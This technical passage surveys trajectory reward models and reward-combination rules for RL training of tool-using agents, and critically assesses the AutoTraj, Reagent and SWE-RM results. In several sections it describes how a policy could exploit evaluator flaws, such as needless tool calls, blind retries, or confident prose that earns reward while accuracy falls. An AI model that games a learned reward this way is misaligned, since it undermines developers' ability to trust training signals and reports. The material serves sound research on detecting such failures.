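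Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's rollouts may give nearly equal scores to another's. A check on the starting policy can therefore go out of date as training changes the rollouts.

### Results on whole tool-use trajectories

Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 trajectory pairs that Wang and colleagues built, measures the pairwise accuracy of existing evaluators. Guessing would give 50%. The average accuracy weights seven groups of pairs equally, and four of those groups are about planning.

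| Evaluator | Average | Hard planning over several user turns | Recovering from tool errors | Refusing unsafe requests | No suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (compares two trajectories) | 69.96% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (one score each) | 69.21% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 (compares two trajectories) | 68.54% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.7% |
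| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (one score each) | 66.46% | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% | 65.5% |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average. The best model that outputs a single scalar score was less than a point behind, and that gap is too small to matter with this many pairs. Size alone did not help, since a scalar model with 27 billion parameters averaged only 52.8%. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

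All six scalar models scored between 49% and 59% on refusals. There were only 51 pairs, so none of these results is clearly different from guessing. The better refusals are much shorter on average, but these models evidently did not use length as a shortcut.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. It fell most for language models that read both trajectories together, which doubles the input. No single trajectory in the set exceeds 29,622 tokens, even with its tool descriptions, so inputs above 32,000 must contain two trajectories, and there are probably few of them. On pairs with more than 30 turns, however, the language models still averaged 65.8%, while the scalar models fell to 52.0%. Reading one trajectory at a time therefore doesn't by itself make a scalar model a safe choice for long agent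 tasks.

The errors follow patterns that a policy could learn to exploit:

- **Needless tool calls.** When no tool was needed, evaluators often marked down a direct answer and preferred an agent that made irrelevant calls. They seem to treat more tool use as more help.
- **Blind retries.** After a tool error, evaluators tended to give credit for any further attempt, even an exact repeat of the failed call. An agent that sends the same broken search three times may then score as well as one that reads the error message and corrects the query.
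- **Outdated plans.** Suppose a user first asks about the Empire State Building and then switches to the Chrysler Building. Weak evaluators often preferred an agent that completed the original request over one that followed the change.
- **Poor refusals.** Evaluators preferred the excuse that a tool was missing to a refusal on grounds of safety. They also overlooked a harmful final step when it came after many helpful ones.

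Wang and colleagues found that redundant calls were the main fault in 53.9% of the benchmark's worse planning trajectories, and blind retries were the main fault in 27.2% of its worse error-recovery trajectories. AutoTraj's reward model may well be biased toward too few tool calls, because its training pairs favor short, confident trajectories, so it needs test pairs in which the longer trajectory is better.

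### Other tests of agent reward models

Few public tests cover exactly what a trajectory reward model scores, so a good result on one may not carry over. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 web-browsing trajectories, which experts labeled for success, harmful side effects and pointless repetition. About 70% of the trajectories that the best language model judge accepted had actually succeeded.

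When the benchmarks' official rules marked a trajectory as successful, they were right 83.8% of the time, but they identified only 55.9% of the successful trajectories. A developer who uses such rules as labels to compute AUC or calibration may therefore count many good trajectories as bad. Exact matching in question answering causes a milder form of this problem when it rejects a correct answer that is worded differently.

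*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 of these trajectories. One small model, Kev-4B, detected repetition well (AUC 0.93) but side effects poorly (AUC 0.62, based on only 19 cases). It never put the probability of a side effect above 0.425, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would have missed every side effect. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) extends comparisons with human labels to agents that operate phones.

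Several tests cover less than a whole trajectory. In TRBench-BFCL, by Li and colleagues, the reward model picks the better of two replies at one point in a conversation. *ToolRM* (2025), an IBM project with the same name as Li and colleagues' models, tested whether reward models could tell correct tool calls from incorrect ones, and found that most of those that did well on general benchmarks did poorly on this test.

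*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested step-level reward models on 984 choices between a right and a wrong next action. On two sets of tasks, higher accuracy was associated with larger gains from best-of-8 selection, and models with accuracy below 50% often made the agent perform worse. Reward models trained for mathematics or web browsing averaged only 49% to 53% accuracy.

*ParaRecover* (2026) asks an agent to find the faulty step in a trajectory with several simultaneous tool calls and decide how to recover. *Counsel* (2026) examines whether judges criticise agents from their own model family less often. The question matters for AutoTraj because its policy, repair model and reward model all belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

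### A checklist

None of these checks has an agreed pass mark, so it helps to run simple baselines through the same tests, such as random scores, a classifier given only length and style, and a model like Z whose scores are based only on how hard the query is. AUC and calibration also depend on how "good" is defined. If it means a correct answer, they measure something that AutoTraj's answer reward already supplies. To check how well the reward model ranks correct trajectories, a developer needs quality labels for them, preferably from people.

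| Check | Sign of trouble | What it predicts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy on two correct trajectories | Close to 50% | Random preferences in groups where every answer is right |
| Pairwise accuracy on the policy's own rollouts | Far below accuracy on the held-out pairs | Reward rises while real performance stalls or falls |
| Best-of-n selection | No better than random, or worse as $n$ grows | The largest reward often goes to a bad rollout |
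| AUC within each query | Close to 0.5 | Many updates favor bad rollouts over good ones, and training may become unstable |
| Calibration | Scores far above or below the success rate | Fixed thresholds and sums with other rewards work badly, even if the ranking is sound |
| Spread of scores within a group | No larger than the effect of rewording | Slow learning, or amplified noise under GRPO |
| Pairs with a planted fault | The trajectory with needless calls, blind retries or an outdated plan wins | The policy learns that fault |
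| Accuracy by length and number of turns | A sharp fall on long trajectories | Unreliable rewards on the tasks that need the most steps |

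## Combining the trajectory score with the answer and format rewards

GRPO needs one reward per rollout, so a developer who has a trajectory reward model must combine its score with the answer and format rewards. The rule for combining them determines which groups of rollouts the score affects and how strongly. The score's effect can differ greatly from what the weights in the formula suggest.

### AutoTraj's gated rule

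Let $F_1$ be the F1 score of a rollout's answer and $s$ its trajectory score. Gong and colleagues set the reward to

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is valid and } F_1 = 0 \\ \min\big(F_1 + 0.2\,\max(s, 0),\ 3\big) & \text{if the format is valid and } F_1 > 0 \end{cases}$$

A fully correct answer with a trajectory score of 0.9 earns a reward of 1.18. If the answer gets no credit, the reward is 0, however good the search was.

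The condition on $F_1$ is a gate, so the trajectory score counts only when that condition is met. Gong and colleagues added it so that faulty reasoning would not earn a positive reward. They describe the gate as open only for correct predictions, but wrong answers that partly match the reference also pass it.

The format penalty can provide a training signal when the answer rewards are all the same. If three rollouts end in wrong answers and a fourth breaks the format, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, and training makes the malformed output less likely. If all four break the format, every reward is −1 and the group produces no update.

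### Sums without a gate

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, used a simpler rule to train an agent called Reagent-R, which has six tools, including web search and a code interpreter:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,s$$

The reward model writes an analysis and a critique of the trajectory, then scores the trajectory between 0 and 1. This score counts toward the reward whether or not the answer is right, so a careful search that ends in a wrong answer still receives some reward.

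Because the trajectory score is limited, this sum is at most 0.3 for a wrong answer and at least 1 for a right one, so no wrong answer can outrank a right one. AutoTraj's scores come from a ranking loss and have no such limits. If AutoTraj dropped its gate and kept the weight of 0.2, a wrong answer would outrank a right one whenever its trajectory score was more than 5 points higher.

Developers also use ungated sums without a learned reward model. *EnvFactory* (2026) adds two rewards, one for matching a reference sequence of tool calls and one for leaving the database in the right state, then subtracts a penalty for long sequences.

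### The same group under both rules

Suppose four rollouts for one query have trajectory scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. All have a valid format, and each answer is either fully right or fully wrong. Both rules use a weight of 0.2 here, so they differ only in the gate.

| Right answers | Rule | Rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | Gated | 1.18, 1.06, 0, 0 | 1.10, 0.89, −1.00, −1.00 |
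| First two | Ungated | 1.18, 1.06, 0.16, 0.02 | 1.11, 0.88, −0.86, −1.13 |
| None | Gated | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| None | Ungated | 0.18, 0.06, 0.16, 0.02 | 1.12, −0.67, 0.82, −1.27 |
| All | Either | 1.18, 1.06, 1.16, 1.02 | 1.12, −0.67, 0.82, −1.27 |

When two answers are right, the rules give nearly the same results, because most of the variance comes from the answer reward. The ungated sum also separates the two failures, more strongly discouraging the rollout that scored 0.1 than the one that scored 0.8.

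On the hardest queries, where every rollout fails, the gated rule gives no update. AutoTraj therefore learns no more from these queries than it would from answers alone, although Gong and colleagues present the trajectory reward as a remedy for sparse rewards.

The ungated sum does produce a large update in this case. The highest-scoring failed rollout gets an advantage of 1.12, about the same as the best correct rollout in the mixed group, and the reward model alone determines which failed rollout that is. If it scores a nearly successful search highest, the update may bring the policy closer to a right answer. But a reward model that gives higher scores to confident prose teaches the policy to write confidently even when its answer is wrong, and the answer reward can't correct this until at least one rollout succeeds.

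### Why a small weight may not limit the score

When all the answers are right, the rewards are $R_i = 1 + w s_i$, where $w$ is the weight of the trajectory score. Their mean is $1 + w\bar{s}$ and their standard deviation is $w\,\mathrm{std}(s)$, so

$$A_i = \frac{w\,(s_i - \bar{s})}{w\,\mathrm{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\mathrm{std}(s)}$$

The trajectory score's weight cancels in GRPO's normalization, so a weight of 0.02 would give the same four advantages as 0.2: 1.12, −0.67, 0.82 and −1.27. The weight affects the advantages only when AutoTraj's rule cuts or caps a score, or when the weight is so small that the constant in GRPO's denominator becomes important.

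The weight therefore limits the reward model's influence only when the answer rewards also vary. In the mixed group under the gated rule, the first two rollouts are both right and their advantages differ by 0.21. When all four answers are right, they differ by 1.79. The second rollout's advantage drops from +0.89 to −0.67, so training now makes a correct rollout less likely because the reward model scored others higher. This is useful if its score of 0.3 reflects a lucky guess, but harmful if the score is noise. All-right groups also become more common as the policy improves, which gives the reward model more influence late in training. The cancellation may partly explain why Fan and colleagues saw little difference between weights of 0.2 and 0.4.

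Dr. GRPO omits the division by the group's standard deviation. The advantages in the all-right group then become 0.075, −0.045, 0.055 and −0.085, compared with 0.62, 0.50, −0.56 and −0.56 in the mixed group under the gated rule. With a weight of 0.2, the trajectory score now has a small effect compared with answer correctness, as a developer would expect. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) uses undivided advantages for all its training methods, partly because with two rollouts the division preserves only the sign of the reward difference.

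The drawback is slower learning on hard queries. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 0 and 1, a query's update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{g}_{\text{right}} - \bar{g}_{\text{wrong}}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are right, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and the two averages are the directions that make right and wrong rollouts more likely. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. With eight rollouts, a query with one success then gets 44% of the factor of an evenly split query, instead of 66%. In a simulated training run, GRPO continued to improve on the hardest queries while Dr. GRPO stalled.

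Dropping the division can also make a small reward ineffective. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76.33% of the time. Without the division, this fell to 0%, although average accuracy fell only from 30.18% to 29.26%. The team attributes the failure to unstable training. The difference in scale probably contributed, since the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward and, without the division, the update no longer enlarges small differences. A trajectory score with a weight of 0.2 could become ineffective in the same way.

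**Normalising each reward separately.** GDPO applies GRPO's normalisation to each reward on its own, then multiplies the results by their weights and adds them:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,A_i^{\text{trajectory}}$$

In the group where every answer is right, the answer part is 0 and the advantages are 0.22, −0.13, 0.16 and −0.25. The weight again affects the advantages, and the answer reward has its normal effect in groups with both right and wrong answers. A final step rescales the whole batch by one factor, which leaves the balance between groups unchanged. In the tool-calling experiment, average accuracy was 32.81% with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.66% with GDPO and 76.33% with GRPO. *TACO* (2026), a training method for tool-using agents, also normalises its answer and process rewards separately.

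Normalising the rewards separately still stretches tiny score gaps to a standard size, so noise from the reward model enters the update, but at a fifth of full strength.

Liu and colleagues also found that a gate, which grants an easy reward only when a harder goal is met, can control the easy reward better than a small weight can. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for right answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying short was much easier, and the model learned it first, at the expense of accuracy. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. When only right answers could earn the length reward, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO, but more responses exceeded the limit (12.3% instead of 0.2% with GDPO). If a policy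 can raise its trajectory score by changing its wording, that score is also an easy reward, which is a reason to gate it.

### The cut at zero and the cap at 3

AutoTraj sets negative trajectory scores to zero, so a poor trajectory never reduces the reward for a right answer. But the zero point of the reward model's scores is arbitrary, so this can remove part or all of its ranking.

Suppose training had placed all four scores in the example 0.5 lower, at 0.4, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.4. The cut sets both negative scores to 0, so the second and fourth rollouts tie, and the all-right group's advantages become 1.26, −0.98, 0.70 and −0.98. If the scores were 1 lower instead of 0.5, no rollout would earn a bonus and the group would give no update.

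One can keep the guarantee wherever the zero point lies by taking the rollouts that pass the gate and subtracting their lowest trajectory score from each of their scores before adding the bonus. The worst of these rollouts then gets a bonus of 0, and the rest get positive bonuses.

The cap at 3 does little to keep the trajectory score in check. A fully right answer reaches it only with a trajectory score of 10. At much lower scores, a partly right answer can already beat a fully right one:

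- $F_1 = 0.3$ and a trajectory score of 5 give $0.3 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.3$.
- $F_1 = 1$ and a trajectory score of 1 give $1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.2$.

In general, the less accurate rollout gets the higher combined reward if its lead in trajectory score is more than five times its deficit in F1. The wrong answer "Battle of Peleliu" had an F1 of 0.57, so a lead of about 2.1 points would give it a higher reward than the right answer. In the ranking model, a gap of that size corresponds to about 90% confidence that the higher-scoring trajectory is better, which is not extreme.

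A stricter gate would help, such as one that gives the bonus only when F1 is at least 0.8. Another option is to multiply the bonus by the answer's credit. *LexiHorizon* (2026) does this for a search agent, whose bonus for making more tool calls depends on how accurate a language model judged the answer to be. Multiplying AutoTraj's bonus in the same way would give the partly right rollout $0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 5 = 0.6$, half the reward of the fully right one.

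Multiplying the whole reward is a more drastic change. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer questions about large images by zooming in on parts of them. A language model that can also read images scores each search by comparing it with a record of how a person searched the same image. The reward is this process score if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong. In the example with two right answers, the rewards would be 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0, and the advantages 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so the second rollout would not be reinforced even though its answer is right. If the third answer were right as well, the second rollout's advantage would fall to −0.54, whereas AutoTraj's rule would give it +0.43. Using a pure product therefore requires the developer to trust the process score nearly as much as the answer check.

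### HERO: rescaling within right and wrong answers

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, introduced a rule called HERO at Meta. A program called a verifier first accepts or rejects each answer. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores separately among the accepted and the rejected answers in a group:

$$u = \frac{s - \min s}{\max s - \min s + \epsilon}, \qquad R = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the verifier accepts} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the verifier rejects} \end{cases}$$

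The minimum and maximum are computed separately for accepted and rejected answers, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, accepted answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05. If the first two of the four answers in the example are right, the rewards are 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05, and the advantages are 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09.

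This solves both problems with AutoTraj's cut and cap. Shifting or stretching all the raw scores has practically no effect on the rewards, so the zero point doesn't matter, and a rejected answer can never outrank an accepted one. But HERO ignores the size of the score gaps, so two accepted answers always end up 0.1 apart, whether their raw scores differ by 0.01 or by 10.

The narrow range limits the reward model's influence only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the four answers are all wrong or all right, and the training code divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are again 1.12, −0.67, 0.82 and −1.27.

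HERO also gives each query a weight that grows with the spread of its scores. The published formula multiplies every reward in a group by this weight, so dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it too. Tao and colleagues call the step "advantage reweighting", so their code may apply the weight after the division, where it would still have an effect. Removing the weight lowered the score on hard-to-verify problems from 73.2 to 69.4.

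Tao and colleagues tested HERO on mathematics problems without any tools. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems whose answers a program could check, then tested it on four sets of easily checked problems and two sets whose answers, such as complicated formulas, are hard to check automatically.

| Reward in training | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
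| Verifier only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Language model as verifier | 58.1 | 62.5 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

HERO did best on both. The third row suggests that part of its advantage comes from better recognition of right answers. On the hard-to-verify problems, replacing the verifying program with an ordinary language model that judges answers right or wrong raised the result by 5.4 points, without any graded scores. HERO raised it by 9.2. In a separate test on 750 answers, the verifying program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones. Some of the answers it rejects during training are therefore right, and a reward model can score them above the rest.

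In an ablation that supports this reading, Tao and colleagues found graded scores more useful among rejected answers than among accepted ones. Grading only the rejected answers raised the score on one hard-to-verify set from 62.2 to 68.4. AutoTraj's gate instead grades only the answers that earn credit. Ignoring the rest should hurt AutoTraj less, because F1 gives some credit to most right answers with different wording. But an answer such as "forty-two" scores 0 when the reference is "42", and the trajectory score can't raise it.

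Using a weighted sum of the two rewards worked badly. With verifier weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, training on the sum gave scores between 60.2 and 61.4 on the same hard-to-verify set, compared with 61.0 for the verifier alone and 73.2 for HERO. Tao and colleagues conclude that naive blending makes training unstable. The scale of the raw scores may be the cause. In a run that used only the reward model on hard-to-verify problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% to below 20%. If the blend used such raw scores, even a reward model weighted at 0.1 could outweigh a verifier that contributes at most 0.9. Reagent-R's ungated sum avoids this problem because its scores cannot exceed 1.

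The gains were smaller on a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B. After training on the same kind of problems, HERO averaged 32.6 on the two hard-to-verify sets, compared with 30.3 for the verifier alone, but it scored lower than the verifier on one of them. None of these experiments included searches, tool results or code execution. They support keeping a learned score within bounds set by a verifier, but they don't show that a trajectory score would bring similar gains to a tool-using agent.

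### Resampling and skipping groups with no variance

DAPO deals with unanimous groups without a reward model. It discards every group in which all rollouts earned the same reward and samples more queries to fill the batch. Bay and Yearick used success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that 44% of groups would be unanimous with eight rollouts per problem. Filling a batch would then take about 1.8 times as many groups.

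Discarding groups makes each update more informative, but the policy learns nothing from the discarded queries. To learn from hard queries, the policy needs more attempts at each one, and these help only if it sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds 5% of the time, there is an 81% chance that four rollouts all fail and a 54% chance that twelve do. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a query needs 69 rollouts to give, on average, 95% of the update that an unlimited group would.

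Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, combine several remedies to train agents that operate a simulated personal computer. They sample up to three times as many rollouts for a task as they need, then pick a group that contains both high and low rewards. A program checks several conditions for each task, and a failed rollout earns 0.1 times the share of conditions it meets. Suppose that four failed rollouts meet 3, 1, 2 and 0 of five conditions. Their rewards are 0.06, 0.02, 0.04 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34. When every rollout in a group fails, the factor of 0.1 cancels in the division, so the low maximum reward does not make the update smaller.

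Removing this partial credit lowered the trained agent's average over eight benchmarks from 53.42 to 51.17, though three of the eight scores rose. When every rollout breaks the format, a case that gives AutoTraj no update, the team assigns each of four such rollouts a fixed advantage of −0.5.

Resampling relies only on the answer check, so it avoids the reward model's errors, but it requires extra rollouts, which take a lot of time and compute when each one involves many tool calls. It also discards groups in which every answer is correct, where a trajectory score could train the policy to favor sound searches over lucky guesses.

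A developer who uses both methods has to choose which reward the filter tests. If it tests the answer reward, it removes every group whose answers are all right or all wrong before the trajectory score can affect that group. If it tests the total reward, it keeps nearly every group whose answers are all right, because two trajectories rarely get exactly the same score. Under a gated rule, it still removes groups whose answers are all wrong.

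### When to use each rule

A gated sum like AutoTraj's suits tasks where the answer check is reliable, the policy can solve most queries at least some of the time, and the developer mainly wants to discourage lucky or wasteful successes. It is also the cautious choice when the reward model was trained on only a few thousand pairs. Normalising the two rewards separately makes the weight on the trajectory score matter in groups where every answer is right, and a stricter gate prevents wrong answers that share a few words with the correct one from earning the bonus.

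An ungated sum makes sense if many queries have no successful rollouts and tests have shown that the reward model can rank failures by how close they came to succeeding. The model's scores should have fixed limits, so that no wrong answer can receive a higher total reward than a right one.

HERO's rescaling is better when the scores come from a ranking loss and have no fixed scale, or when the answer check often rejects correct answers. But its graded scores for rejected answers carry the same risk as an ungated sum when every answer in the group is actually wrong.

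*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) reverses the gate for tool-using agents and uses the process reward only to rank failed trajectories. Success there already means meeting every item on a checklist, so the process reward has nothing left to distinguish among successful trajectories. This would not suit question answering, where an agent can reach a right answer through bad research.

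When the reward model does poorly on pairs of correct trajectories or on the policy's own failures, it is better to leave its score out and use the computation for more rollouts.

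## Testing whether the trajectory score improves on answer-only rewards

Gong and colleagues claim that adding a trajectory score makes an agent more accurate, and its training more stable, than answer-only rewards do. To test the accuracy claim, one can train two agents that differ only in their reward and give both the same questions. To test the stability claim, one must first define stability, which could mean at least four things.

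| Meaning of "more stable" | How to measure it | Evidence on trajectory scores |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother progress | Ups and downs in test accuracy from one checkpoint to the next | AutoTraj and SWE-RM plot training curves |
| Less variation between seeds | Standard deviation of final accuracy over repeated runs | No figures in the main results of AutoTraj, Reagent or SWE-RM |
| Fewer groups without signal | Share of groups in which every rollout earns the same reward | No figures in those results either |
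| No collapse | Share of runs in which accuracy falls and does not recover | SWE-RM, where training with a weaker reward model collapsed |

A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the queries. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end several points apart, so if each reward is tested with only one run, a difference in results may come from chance rather than the reward.

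### Ten more contest problems

AutoTraj averaged 34.38 over nine benchmarks. A second agent trained on the same data, but with only the format and answer rewards, averaged 30.30. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Answer-only | With trajectory score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 3.33 | 23.33 | +20.00 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 3.33 | 10.00 | +6.67 |
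| AMC 2023 (contest mathematics) | 42.50 | 47.50 | +5.00 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 78.85 | 79.98 | +1.13 |
| MATH (high-school mathematics) | 69.00 | 69.10 | +0.10 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 28.00 | 28.50 | +0.50 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (facts from several articles) | 28.50 | 29.50 | +1.00 |
| MuSiQue (facts from several articles) | 14.00 | 14.50 | +0.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 5.20 | 7.00 | +1.80 |
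| Average | 30.30 | 34.38 | +4.08 |

The three contest sets, which are small, supply 86% of the gain. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the 20-point gain means seven problems solved instead of one. The gains on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 are two problems each. Across the three sets, the agent with the trajectory score solved 29 of 100 problems and the other agent solved 19. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about −2 to +22 points. Accounting for the fact that both agents attempted the same problems might narrow the interval somewhat, but it also does not include random variation between training runs.

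The average gain on the other six benchmarks is 0.84 points. Gong and colleagues say they used F1 to score the factual questions, but every score they publish on the three sets built from Wikipedia articles is a multiple of 0.5. F1 averages would hardly ever all be multiples of 0.5, while the percentage of correct answers to 200 questions always would be. If they scored answers this way, the trajectory score added one correct answer on HotpotQA, two on 2WikiMultiHopQA and one on MuSiQue.

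All nine differences are positive, which is some evidence that the trajectory score improves on answer-only rewards. This evidence is weaker than nine independent results because all nine differences come from the same pair of trained agents, and one lucky training run can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. The paper does not give the number of seeds.

### A baseline that hardly learned

AutoTraj's ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, gives another reason for caution. It covers four of the nine benchmarks.

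| Training | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Humanity's Last Exam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.33 | 77.63 | 28.00 | 6.40 | 28.84 |
| Then answer and format rewards | 3.33 | 78.85 | 28.50 | 5.20 | 28.97 |
| Then all three rewards | 23.33 | 79.98 | 29.50 | 7.00 | 34.95 |

Reinforcement learning without the trajectory score raised the average by only 0.13 points. Answer-only training usually helps much more, as it did for R1-Zero. The baseline may have had an unsuitable learning rate, too few updates or an unlucky seed, any of which would make the comparison exaggerate the value of the trajectory score. Gong and colleagues favor the explanation that the answer-only signal was too poor, but their results don't show which explanation is right.

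The result of another agent in the comparison, ToRL, makes a poor baseline more likely. ToRL is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that learned to use a code interpreter from answer-only rewards, and it scored 23.33 on AIME 2024, the same as AutoTraj. It is a specialist that scored only 6.5 on HotpotQA, and its trajectories average 1,960 tokens. Still, its AIME result shows that a model of this size can learn to solve seven of the 30 problems without a trajectory reward.

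The ablation also includes an agent fine-tuned without the repaired trajectories, which averaged 28.77. The label in the results suggests that its reinforcement learning kept the trajectory score. If so, the score brought no visible gain without the repaired examples. However, the text describes this variant as equivalent to the ordinary two-stage baseline, which would mean that it had no trajectory score. That description is probably a mistake, because the baseline's published scores match the row for removing the trajectory reward instead.

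Gong and colleagues also say AutoTraj is data-efficient, because it matched Tool-Star on several benchmarks with about 4,000 reinforcement learning examples. But Tool-Star was first fine-tuned on 54,000 different examples and AutoTraj on 13,116, so the two differ in more than their rewards. An answer-only run on the same 4,000 examples would have been a better test of the trajectory score.

### A score, then a score with critiques

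The evidence from Reagent is broader. Fan and colleagues built its reward model, Agent-RRM, from Qwen3-8B. They collected trajectories from several agents of different sizes to cover many kinds of error, and had GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, write an analysis, a short critique and a score from 0 to 1 for each trajectory. They instructed it to look for needless, missing or repeated tool calls, invented file names and unverified guesses, and never to reveal the right answer. They first trained Agent-RRM to imitate 28,000 of these judgments, then trained it on 90,000 more examples with GRPO.

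The agents also started from Qwen3-8B. They imitated 55,600 successful trajectories by DeepSeek-V3.1, then went through 300 steps of reinforcement learning with eight rollouts per query. One agent was rewarded only for correct answers. Reagent-R's reward added 0.3 times Agent-RRM's score. Reagent-U used the critiques as well as the score. After each first attempt, it read the critique and tried again, and GRPO compared the first and second attempts in one group. It gets no critiques during testing.

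On the 103 text questions of GAIA, a test of general assistants, the three agents scored 34.0%, 36.9% and 43.7%. The table converts the percentages into numbers of correct answers for the benchmarks where the gaps are easiest to interpret.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer-only | With score | With score and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (text) | 103 | 35 | 38 | 45 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 100 | 32 | 41 | 43 |
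| Humanity's Last Exam (subset) | 500 | 34 | 50 | 54 |
| WebWalkerQA | 680 | 296 | 308 | 314 |
| Bamboogle | 125 | 77 | 91 | 96 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 454 | 461 | 469 |

Reagent-R solved three more GAIA questions than the answer-only agent, a difference well within chance. The effect was also inconsistent across difficulty levels, with Reagent-R solving four more of the easiest questions, three fewer of the middle ones and two more of the hardest. The gains of 14 questions on Bamboogle, 16 on Humanity's Last Exam and nine on xbench are more convincing. The score raised the average across all 12 benchmarks by 3.6 points, and no single benchmark accounts for more than about a quarter of that gain. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA rose by about 2 points each and MuSiQue by 0.2. Fan and colleagues write that Reagent-R beat the answer-only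 agent on every benchmark, but it scored lower on GSM8K, at 94.1% against 94.5%.

The baseline is also stronger than AutoTraj's. Qwen3-8B solved 22 of the GAIA questions before this training and 35 after fine-tuning followed by answer-only reinforcement learning. Reagent-R's total gain over the original model was 16 questions, so 13 of those 16 came without the reward model.

Reagent-U's further gain of seven questions is harder to credit to the critiques, because its second attempts double the number of rollouts per query. An answer-only agent with 16 rollouts per query would show how much of the gain could come from extra sampling. The critiques seem to carry useful information. With them, an untrained Qwen3-8B solved 26 GAIA questions on its second attempt, up from 22, and 17 AIME 2024 problems, up from 14. That comparison didn't include a second attempt without a critique, so some of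 the improvement may come from trying twice.

Agent-RRM learned its judgments from a model 15 times its size, so part of the benefit may come from the stronger model's knowledge. AutoTraj's reward model was trained on labels from a formula and has less of that knowledge. A team that copies Reagent without access to a good judge may see a smaller gain.

### Adding a score to software tests

Shum and colleagues tried a trajectory score in a field where the ordinary reward is itself unreliable. A program checks each of the agent's software fixes by running tests, but many of the tests come from automated pipelines and may reject good fixes or accept bad ones. The combined reward adds SWE-RM's score $s$, between 0 and 1, to the result of the tests:

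$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if the agent finishes but the tests fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish} \end{cases}$$

The score has a weight of 1 here, five times the weight in AutoTraj, and no gate. A failed fix can get almost as much reward as a successful one, but not more.

The agent was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. It was trained with GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole output instead of one per token. With the combined reward, the agent solved 54.8% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when the reward came only from the tests. The 15-task gap is about as large as its standard error, assuming the two results are independent.

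Results on four other benchmarks point the same way:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

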